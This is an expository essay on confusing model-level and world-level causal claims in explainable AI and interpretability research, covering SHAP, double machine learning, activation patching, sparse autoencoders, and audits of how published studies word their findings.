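Causal language about a model's output can easily turn into a claim about the world. In *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, Liu and Ungar (2021) discuss a model that predicts patients' risk of death. They argue that the marginal Shapley value is causal because it shows how the output responds when one sets a feature to a given value. That is true of the output, but they then motivate causal explanations by asking what happens to patients' mortality if we change their blood pressure, which is a question about the patients.

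They also suggest combining the blood pressure measurements into one feature, because drugs seldom change systolic pressure without changing diastolic pressure too. Changing the combined feature is closer to something a doctor could do. In their health survey data, the separate measurements all ranked below an index of poverty, but the combined feature ranked above everything except age and sex. The score is still for predicted survival, however, and the model could be relying on blood pressure as a sign of some other illness.

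Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Explaining a machine is easier in one respect, because its output depends only on its inputs. Once the analyst holds the other inputs fixed, no unmeasured confounder remains. To explain a real-world outcome, the analyst has to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, which may be false.

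A claim about a model's output can require knowledge of the world. Zhao imagines two features, X₁ and X₂, that are each 1 or −1 at random, and a model that returns X₂. Changing only the value of X₁ entered into the model doesn't change the output. But if X₂ is the product of X₁ and a hidden random sign, reversing X₁ in the world would reverse X₂, and therefore the output. The data would look the same if X₁ had no effect on X₂, so we can't tell from the data or the model whether it does.

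Confounding can also return when an explanation uses broader features than the model does. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* makes this point about networks that take pixels as inputs. A researcher may want to know whether a tumour in the image affected the output. If images with tumours more often come from a particular scanner, and the network responds to the scanner's tint, then tumours will be associated with the output even if they have no effect on it.

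### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to infer the causal graph from data instead of asking experts for it. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line if the two are independent, either on their own or when other variables are held fixed. The pattern of independence also determines the direction of some of the remaining lines, which become arrows. A second algorithm estimates the strength of the effect along each arrow.

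Ng and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each feature by intervening on the features, much as Heskes and colleagues do, and multiply it by the feature's share of the total causal strength. They then rescale the scores to add up to the change in the prediction. The rescaling guarantees this sum even if the graph is wrong, so the sum is not evidence that the scores are right. The scores are also hard to interpret because each combines an effect on the model's output with the strength of an effect on the target.

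In the blood test example, the PC algorithm should find the correct graph, C → G ← Y, with enough data. No arrow leads from either feature towards diabetes, so both have a causal strength of zero, and each feature's share of the total is zero divided by zero. The method therefore fails on the correct graph, because it has to divide the whole prediction among causes and neither feature is a cause of diabetes.

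Learned graphs are often wrong, too. Buijsman describes a method by Kalainathan and colleagues that trains networks to imitate the data according to different candidate graphs, then picks the graph that gives the most convincing imitation. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included one false connection in 95 runs, so repeating the analysis would have made the mistake look reliable. Methods like the PC algorithm yield weaker claims and may leave the direction of an arrow open. With only two associated variables, no test of independence can show which affects the other.

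A learned graph can be good enough under favourable assumptions. Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 systems with linear relationships and a particular noise distribution, a combination that allows the direction of the graph's arrows to be recovered from the data. When they used a learned graph, intervening on a feature that was mainly a collider correctly left the other feature's importance unchanged. Researchers with real data have to argue that such assumptions hold.

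### Machine learning built to estimate effects

Other methods start from a graph and use machine learning to estimate one effect well. Double machine learning, developed by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, is based on two equations:

Y = θ·T + g(X) + noise

T = m(X) + noise

Here Y is the outcome, T the treatment and X the confounders. θ is the effect of treatment, while g and m can be complicated functions. The analyst trains one model to predict the treatment from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from the confounders. The analyst then subtracts each prediction from the true value, which leaves the part that the confounders can't account for. The slope of the leftover outcome against the leftover treatment is the estimate of θ.

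In the hospital example, the first model predicts an 80% chance of treatment for severe patients and 20% for mild ones. The second predicts death rates of 42% and 9%. The leftovers are:

| Patients | Number | Leftover treatment | Leftover deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 400 | −0.2 | +1 point |
| Mild, treated | 100 | +0.8 | −4 points |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | −0.8 | +8 points |
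| Severe, treated | 400 | +0.2 | −2 points |

To find the slope, we multiply the two leftovers in each row together, then by the number of patients, and add up the results to get −1,200. We then divide by the sum of the squared treatment leftovers, 160, which gives −7.5 points, the same as before. The match is exact because treatment varied equally among mild and severe patients. If it had varied more in one group, this simple version would give more weight to that group, where doctors were less consistent about whom to treat.

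This procedure would be unnecessary with a perfect predictive model, whose partial dependence plot already gave −7.5. But real models simplify, and one that underestimates the importance of severity will attribute to the treatment some of the deaths that severity caused. In double machine learning, the resulting error in the estimated effect depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if both are fairly accurate. Analysts also train the models on different patients from those used to estimate the slope, which prevents overfitting from distorting it.

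Causal forests, introduced by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, estimate how an effect varies between people. An ordinary decision tree splits patients into groups with different outcomes, whereas a tree in a causal forest splits them into groups with different *treatment effects*. It could separate the mild patients, for whom the drug prevents 5 deaths per 100, from the severe ones, for whom it prevents 10. The forest averages many such trees.

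Neither method can adjust for an unrecorded confounder. Without the severity column, both would estimate that the drug raises deaths by 15 points, and with enough patients the confidence interval would be narrow. Double machine learning would not have solved the asthma problem by itself either, although Buijsman uses that case to introduce it. The records did not show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care, and no analysis of those records can supply that information.

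Buijsman argues that such methods can nevertheless produce scientific explanations. He relies on Woodward's account, in which an explanation shows what would have happened if the cause had been different. In his example, Cao and colleagues studied whether chemical dispersants help microbes break down spilled oil. They began with a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate the strength of each arrow. The dispersants increased the number and productivity of the microbial cells, which sped up the breakdown of the oil. However, the overall effect varied with salinity, and dispersants slowed the breakdown when salinity was low and sped it up when salinity was high.

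Even if the scientists' graph provides most of the explanation, the models in the oil study seem to contribute to it on Woodward's account, as long as the graph is right. They estimated the sizes of the *effects*, which one needs to work out what would happen with more dispersant or saltier water. This distinguishes the study from Buijsman's case of PkANN, a network that reproduces simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe to within 1%. Buijsman argues that the physics in the simulations explains the distribution, while the network only makes the values easier to calculate.

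Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive models. Researchers can sometimes extract a simplified set of causal equations from a trained network, but an accurate summary of the pneumonia model would still include the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. He therefore treats such equations as hypotheses to test.

### What an experiment adds

In an experiment, the researcher controls who gets the treatment. If the hospital had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, about half the patients in each group would have been severely ill. The plain death rates would have been about 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it, and nobody would have needed to record severity or even know that it mattered. In the causal graph, the coin toss deletes every arrow into treatment, including those from confounders no one has thought of.

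Zhao and Hastie say that partial dependence plots should suggest hypotheses and not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. In one of their examples, which uses data on 39,797 online news articles, the emotional tone of a title was associated with differences of up to 30% in how often people shared the article. After adjustment for the other features, the estimated effect was at most 10%. A publisher could easily test this estimate by randomly assigning readers different titles for the same article.

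Other causes are harder to assign at random. Nobody can give randomly chosen people asthma, and a hospital could not ethically deny intensive care to patients who clearly need it. It could randomise patients when doctors are unsure whether they need it, but the result would apply directly only to similar patients. For other patients, doctors would still have to rely on records and on assumptions about why each patient received the care they did.

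## Causal claims about the model's internals

Researchers who experiment on a trained network face none of these obstacles. They can set any number inside it to any value, run it again on the same input and compare the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in the network, as precisely as they like, and reproduce the result perfectly. They can therefore establish what causes a network's output far more firmly than doctors can usually establish what saves a patient, although whatever causes the output may not cause anything else.

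*Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare research hub CHAI, describes a model for detecting brain tumours in scans. The model classified one scan correctly, but the part of the image that caused this output was the patient's eyeball, which did not cause the tumour.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz et al., 2024) calls claims about the model M-type and claims about the world W-type. The two are hardest to tell apart when the model's output is an event in the world. In one of the paper's examples, a bank lets a model decide on loans and tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. This is a true causal claim about the bank's decision, but buying pets to get the loan does not make an applicant more likely to repay it.

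### Inputs that are enough for an output

The tool that identified the eyeball is ReX. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) based it on the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. ReX treats every pixel as either visible or masked (replaced with a fixed value). An explanation is a smallest set of visible pixels that is enough for the network to return the original classification.

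Trying every set would take far too long, so ReX approximates:

1. It divides the image into four parts and runs the network with different parts masked.
2. It gives each part a degree of responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that is enough by itself gets 1. If the smallest set that works has five parts, each gets 1/5.
3. It divides the parts with high responsibility further and repeats the test.
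4. It ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them in that order until the original classification returns.

In tests by Chockler and colleagues, the resulting explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average.

The result depends on the masking value, and *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to three-dimensional brain scans, describes the right choice as debatable. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 145 after a breakfast of 50 grams, and the clinic's rule diagnoses diabetes. If we mask with the average patient's values, the reading alone is enough for the diagnosis, so its responsibility is 1. If we mask breakfast with 110 grams instead, the diagnosis requires both numbers, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

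A set of pixels may be sufficient for a classification without being necessary. If a photograph shows two ladybirds, either may be enough for the classification "ladybird", and masking one may not change it. ReX can therefore also search for sets of pixels that are sufficient and whose removal changes the classification, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls complete explanations.

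CHAI calls ReX causal and says that people should not interpret SHAP or LIME causally. This slightly overstates the contrast, since KernelSHAP and LIME also run the model on altered inputs. But they summarise many changes in one score, whereas ReX reports a specific change that anyone can check by running the network once.

### Replacing part of a computation

Mechanistic interpretability looks for causes inside the network. Its basic experiment is activation patching, which copies activations, the numbers that the network's units produce, from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

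1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one part with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other parts.

A large shift means that the part carries information about the landmark. The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the second prompt would instead show where the model stores the prompt's language. The experiment cannot detect parts that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

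This version tests whether a part's normal activations are necessary for "Rome". Copying in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If a part C is active only when A and B both are, corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore miss both A and B.

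Some networks also have backup parts that become active when researchers disable the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled part seemed less than a third as important as it was in normal operation.

Ablation is a simpler experiment that sets activations to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, warns that this pushes the network outside its normal range. This resembles testing a model on data from impossible patients, because the network's response to a state it never enters may reveal little about how it normally works.

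Even a patch that changes the output as expected can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a direction, which is a weighted mixture of several units. Suppose one unit is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A second unit would push the output towards "Rome" if it were active, but it is 0 for both prompts, so neither unit helps the network distinguish the landmarks. If a researcher patches an equal mixture of the two from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, their values change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second unit now pushes the output towards "Rome", and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the landmark in this direction.

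### Testing a network against a simpler algorithm

Patching shows which parts of the network matter but not what they compute. To learn what they compute, researchers can propose a simpler algorithm and test whether the network implements it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory for doing this.

A network that has learned the blood test could work in two ways. It could subtract 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate from the glucose reading and compare the result with a threshold of 109.3. Or it could raise the threshold by 0.4 per gram and compare the original reading with the raised threshold. Both procedures give the same output for every patient, so no experiment on the inputs can distinguish them.

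An interchange intervention can distinguish whether the model's intermediate result is a corrected reading or a threshold. For example, one patient might have a reading of 145 after 100 grams, and another, who has fasted, a reading of 90. The intervention copies the activations that seem to hold the intermediate result from the second patient's run into the first's. If they hold the corrected reading, it becomes 90 and the output falls below 0.1%. If they hold the threshold, it becomes 109.3, and the first patient's reading of 145 gives an output of almost 100%.

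Researchers repeat this for many pairs and count how often the network and the simpler algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share, called the interchange intervention accuracy, to measure faithfulness. This is stricter than comparing outputs alone, because the intermediate steps have to match too. But researchers often have to search for the directions that correspond to each step, which makes the illusion described above a particular risk. Even a perfect score would support claims only about the network, not about patients.

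### Splitting activations into features

The tests so far require a researcher to start with a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders can help find one. Individual units are hard to label because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the units' activations as a combination of features. There are many more features than units, but only a few are active at a time. These features aren't inputs to the model, so "internal features" is a safer name.

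Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied the method to Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. For each gene in a cell, a layer of this network produces a list x of 1,152 activations. The autoencoder calculates

h = W₁·(x − μ) + b

x̂ = W₂·h′ + μ

where μ is the average of x, and h′ is h with all but its 32 largest entries set to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each of the 4,608 entries of h is an internal feature. Kendiukhov looked up the 20 genes that activated each one most strongly, and about half of the internal features matched an entry in a biological database.

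Such a label describes an association between an internal feature and certain inputs. For activations to represent a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that removing the information makes the network perform worse, and that inserting it makes the network treat an input without the property as if it had it. Testing these conditions requires intervening on the activations.

Kendiukhov ran an experiment of the first kind, setting 50 well-labelled internal features to zero one at a time. The output typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the label as for other genes. In a second network, scGPT, the ratio was 0.98, so the labels did not predict where the output would change. The scGPT test was weaker, because Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity level.

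### Three methods that agreed

Intervening on thousands of internal features takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution scores instead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) compared such scores with the measured effects of interventions. The researchers used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 internal features. They trained probes on these features, which are small classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive. They scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from its average.

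To measure the effects, the researchers increased one internal feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods ranked 116 internal features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They matched the measured effects much less well:

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
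|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant. For a simpler linear probe, the three methods reduce to the same formula and so agree perfectly, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05. The correlation for the probe's raw weights was 0.41.

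The way the scores were averaged may explain this. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 reviews and used 100 other reviews as the reference. For the linear probe, the average score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's mean activity in the two samples. Both samples came from the same collection, so this difference, including its sign, is mostly due to chance. All three methods use the same difference, so they agree about it. Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem and did better on the direction of the effects, but their average correlations with the effects were still below 0.15.

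The study doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, because the scores explained the probe while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output. The probe may use information that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because researchers want to learn about the language model. The agreement between the three methods was weak evidence, because they shared a probe, a set of reviews and a reference sample, so an error in any of these would have affected all three.

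### A proposed marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a discovery that began with attribution scores of this kind. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* concerns Pleiades, a network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades uses DNA fragments in a person's blood to predict whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to pick out nine internal features that seemed responsible for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation.

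The evidence about the model consists of gradient scores and a correlation. Goodfire does not describe switching off the nine internal features and measuring the effect. The classifier plausibly relies mainly on fragment length, but an intervention would test this much better.

The evidence about the data is stronger because it doesn't depend on the network. Goodfire fitted a logistic regression to fragment lengths in samples from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from another study. The regression gave a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person 78% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval is 56% to 95%, so fragment length is probably associated with the disease, but the association could be weak. A regression on methylation scored 55%, with an interval of 29% to 79%. The two intervals overlap a lot, so it's uncertain whether fragment length is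 the better marker.

The study establishes very little about the disease itself, as Goodfire acknowledges. Fragment length may reflect the illness, for instance because it depends on how cells die, or it may reflect a confounder such as a medicine that patients take. The regression failed to detect Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But it could also have failed because another laboratory had handled the samples differently. Even so, Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page makes the strong claim that this result, from only 25 people, is the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

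Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's internal features with experiments on real cells in which biologists had suppressed individual genes, including 48 that control other genes. When Geneformer processed data from these cells, at least one feature changed for 92% of all the suppressed genes. But the changes matched the genes known to be controlled by the suppressed gene in only 3 of the 48 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which control which. That is probably right, although the list of known targets is incomplete and the test used only 20 cells per suppressed gene.

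### Whether the findings generalise

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that even a well-run intervention supports less than researchers often conclude. If a network stops refusing harmful requests when some of its parts are ablated, the experiment shows only the average effect of that ablation on the prompts tested. Other parts might be able to do the same job, and the effect might disappear with other prompts. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new kinds of data.

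A further problem with sparse autoencoders is that different sets of internal features can reconstruct the activations equally well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of these features.

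Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well when used to change a model's output. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network uses. Labels are stronger evidence when a baseline does badly. In *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a protein model, 13.7% of the internal features matched a known biological concept, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder.

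One reply is to judge the methods by their usefulness. Nanda and others propose choosing practical tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* applies this approach to AI safety. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would work there but fail elsewhere. This objection seems right for a monitor that must handle unfamiliar cases. It matters less when the test task is the actual job, because success then requires no further inference.

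Another reply is to use sparse autoencoders for discovery, as the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues. Joshi and colleagues would also keep the method, but they want to improve how researchers constrain and evaluate it. For discovery, it matters less that another autoencoder might have produced different internal features. Goodfire could measure fragment length directly in blood, so researchers can check the association in more patients even if nobody finds the same nine internal features again. If an internal feature matches nothing measurable outside the network, scientists have no such check.

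## How often the claims are confused, and what keeps them apart

Several groups have reviewed published studies and counted how often authors conclude more than their analysis supports. Most of these audits cover ordinary statistical models in medicine, where a common mistake is to treat a variable that helps predict an outcome as one that doctors could change to improve that outcome. One audit examines how researchers interpret SHAP and LIME results.

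### Audits of published studies

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 articles published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading health journals. Each article studied one main exposure, such as a drug or a diet, and one main outcome, without assigning the exposure at random. Reviewers picked out the sentence that linked the two and rated how strongly it implied a causal effect. They found no causal implication in 13.8% of abstracts, a weak one in 34.2%, a moderate one in 33.2% and a strong one in 18.7%. The main linking word was most often "associate" and was "cause" in only nine articles.

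About a third of the abstracts also recommended an action. In 44.5% of these, the recommendation implied a causal effect more strongly than the linking sentence did. For example, an author might write that a food is associated with fewer heart attacks and then advise people to eat more of it, which makes sense only if the food prevents heart attacks.

These figures don't show how many articles were wrong, because Haber and colleagues did not judge the evidence, and a careful observational study can support a causal claim. The ratings also depend heavily on the reviewer, as two people working independently agreed on only 35% of the linking sentences. But only 3.8% of the articles reviewed in full presented a formal causal model, so readers could seldom check the assumptions behind an implied effect.

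*Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) reports how often observational medical studies confuse prediction with research into causes. The researchers took 180 studies from leading journals in six medical fields, starting with the January 2018 issues. They checked whether each study's question, method, results and interpretation suited prediction or causal research, and found that 46 studies (26%) mixed the two.

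Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 interpreted predictors as causes, often by suggesting that doctors change them. One presented a risk score for dementia and concluded that a high body mass index was protective. The 127 studies of causes more often had the opposite problem. In 25 of them, researchers chose which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome, which can lead to adjusting for mediators and colliders. One researcher classified most of the studies alone, so another team might have gotten somewhat different numbers.

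Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, adapted this approach to 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and found confusion in 32. The two overall rates aren't directly comparable, because Romo and colleagues chose one narrow topic and also counted the Table 2 fallacy. The rates at which prediction studies interpreted predictors as causes are more comparable, at 15 of 30 for tuberculosis and 14 of 47 in the broader review. Of the 30 tuberculosis prediction studies, 19 proposed interventions on the predictors. According to Romo and colleagues, misreading estimates from predictive studies in this way contributed to the belief that smoking protects against coronavirus infection, which led to unproductive research into nicotine.

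In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One cited study interpreted SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used them to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and to recommend actions to managers.

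The hotel recommendations depend on a causal claim, but the claim about smartphones could describe an association. The 42.5% therefore includes both kinds of claim and doesn't show how many studies confused explanation with causation. Some of the associations may also be real. In simulations where Wang and colleagues knew the true relationships, the explanations often looked reasonable on average. But some were far off even when the model predicted well, mainly when features were correlated.

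Research on the internals of networks has a similar problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight relied at least partly on a test score, such as faithfulness, where they should have stated assumptions. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

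Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section. But they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. This second count therefore shows only that authors rarely mention their assumptions in the title or abstract.

### What readers take from the wording

Ramspek and colleagues cite a survey by Zalpuri and colleagues of 435 people at an international blood transfusion conference. Respondents were asked about a regression model built by stepwise selection, which adds or drops variables according to how well they predict. Sixty per cent agreed with a causal interpretation of the model, and 40% thought stepwise selection was a valid way to adjust for confounding. If most respondents interpreted a prediction model causally, authors can't rely on readers to correct a loosely worded sentence.

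Avoiding the word "cause" may not help much. Haber and colleagues asked 47 reviewers to rate linking words, and 26 thought that "associate" implied causation to at least some degree. The reviewers had volunteered for a study of causal language, so they may not be typical, but their interest in the subject makes careless answers less likely.

Neither study showed anyone a SHAP chart. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 journal articles that used explanation methods, 35 of which used SHAP, and found no structured usability test with human subjects in any of them. Explanation methods are still uncommon in kidney medicine, where *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit one in only 16 of 169 studies. According to that review, using SHAP or LIME does not by itself make an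 explanation clinically meaningful.

Haufe and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not improve how well people and AI systems performed together. In one, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These experiments measure how much people rely on a model, not whether they mistake its explanations for causal claims. A doctor may distrust a model's prediction for one patient and still conclude from its SHAP chart that a fast heart rate causes disability.

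A simple, direct test would be to show doctors a chart in which a fast heart rate has a positive score and ask whether slowing the heart would help the patient. Adding a disclaimer to a random half of the charts would also reveal whether disclaimers work.

### Disclaimers in recent papers

Some medical papers from 2026 explicitly state that SHAP does not show causes. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain and trained models to predict which of them would be severely disabled or dead three months later. The title describes only a prediction model, but one section of the methods has the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", although the text below it states that SHAP does not infer causality.

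That section describes a causal graph, drawn from background knowledge, and an experiment on the model's inputs. Luo and colleagues present the graph's arrows as hypotheses and don't use them to estimate any effect. In the experiment, they changed a borderline patient's imaging measurements and saw the predicted risk change. They took this as support for the hypothesis that uneven density in the blood clot carries information about the patient's future. But the experiment shows only that the model relies on those measurements.

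Luo and colleagues repeat the disclaimer in their results but also use causal wording there. They write that a high score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, "played a protective role". A patient's consciousness on arrival largely reflects how much harm the bleeding has already done, so a high score indicates a better outlook but does not protect the patient. They also write that a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 37 °C and a body mass index above 30 "elevated the risk of poor outcome".

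Their recommendations are more careful. They suggest that hospitals could use the model to decide whom to monitor closely, once other centres have validated it, and add that only trials can show whether this would improve patients' recovery. They do not advise doctors to lower patients' heart rate or weight.

A reader who accepts the disclaimer that SHAP isn't causal could still wrongly assume that the study had established an association between each highly ranked predictor and patient outcomes. SHAP ranked age, heart rate and respiratory rate among the most important predictors, yet none of the three differed significantly between patients with good and poor outcomes. With only 56 poor outcomes, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and a model can also use patterns that don't show up in averages.

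*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fertility treatment, shows another mistake that a warning about causality wouldn't prevent. It used data from 7,773 egg retrievals to predict whether each would lead to a live birth, and SHAP ranked embryo quality second, after the woman's age.

But "embryo quality" in this study is a code that also depends on how many embryos the doctors transferred. Level 3 means one high-quality embryo, while level 4 means two embryos, of which only one is high quality. Fu and colleagues warn against reading the code as a grade for each embryo. Someone who saw only the chart could overestimate the importance of embryo quality, because the code's importance partly comes from transferring two embryos.

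*A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a paper on liver abscesses, states that its researchers "strictly distinguished statistical associations from clinical causal plausibility". This describes an intention, and readers can verify that the researchers followed it only by checking the paper's individual conclusions.

An education study gives a better example of how to word such findings. Hu, Lin and Tang (2026), in *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students*, analysed survey data on 24,947 students with high mathematics scores. They report that a stronger sense of safety, more family support and several other features "generally shifted predictions toward high life satisfaction". This wording describes only a change in the predictions, so it would be accurate even without the disclaimer that Hu and colleagues also include.

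A disclaimer makes the authors' position clear, and a peer reviewer can cite it when asking them to correct a sentence that contradicts it. But it does little to help a reader who sees only a chart or a quotation. Authors can test a draft by deleting the disclaimer and checking whether the remaining sentences claim only what the evidence supports.

### Checklists, guidelines and definitions

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions. They ask authors to specify the model and output, the features, the baseline, the value function, and how they sampled and approximated the scores. Authors should also state the method's mathematical guarantees, test whether the scores depend on what the model has learned, measure faithfulness and stability, and list the failure modes that apply.

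The checklist would prevent readers from confusing different quantities that share a name. In the blood test, breakfast had a Shapley value of −0.184 or −0.325 for the same patient, depending on the value function. A paper that followed the checklist would state which value function it used.

However, no item covers whether a conclusion is about the model, the data or the world. Causal misreading appears only as one of the possible failure modes. Sarpong and Commey's sample report, for a credit-risk model, lists only one failure mode, the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio. A study could follow this sample closely and still claim that reducing a borrower's debt would prevent default. An extra item could have authors label what each conclusion is about. Sarpong and Commey propose the list but don't report testing its effect on authors or readers.

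Medical researchers have TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models that use machine learning. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, say it focuses on complete reporting rather than on how to interpret a model. The items they connect with explanation methods include 12e, on evaluating the model, and 14, on fairness. Such items make it harder to hide a badly performing model, but they don't stop authors from calling a predictor protective, as Luo and colleagues did despite consulting the guideline's AI extension.

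Zhang and colleagues propose three more safeguards. Researchers should check that the explanations make clinical sense, and recalculate the SHAP values on resampled datasets (1,000, for example) to see whether the top features change. They should also assess causal plausibility, and a model should fail if its main explanations rely mostly on predictors without a plausible mechanism.

The stability test would catch rankings that arise by chance. The plausibility test is more doubtful, because a good predictor need not be a cause and a plausible mechanism is easy to find. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, and sedative use is one of its top features. Sedation might make infection more likely, or doctors might sedate the sickest patients, who catch more infections anyway. Sedative use would probably pass the plausibility test in either case,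 and readers could then mistake that result for evidence that sedation causes infection. Zhang and colleagues do state that causal conclusions need separate methods. They illustrate their workflow with this one study and don't measure whether the workflow reduces misreading.

Haufe and colleagues want to change how researchers develop explanation methods in the first place. They object that developers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses, so that the algorithm itself defines what counts as important. They propose six steps instead:

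1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. Turn this into a formal problem with a definition of a correct answer.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether it does.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

For a hiring model, a regulator may want to know whether an applicant's sex unduly affects decisions, while a developer wants to know which features the model can do without. The first two steps would show that these are different problems and that one score can't solve both.

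A formal definition can also show that the available data cannot answer a question. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues, who studied how to advise people on what to change to get a better decision from a model. Defining the problem formally allowed Karimi and colleagues to show that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure, which researchers rarely have.

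Methods designed to ignore suppressor variables do better on benchmarks that test for this, which is some evidence for the approach. But the benchmarks don't test how scientists use the methods, and a scientist can still call a correct association a cause. Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users wanted.

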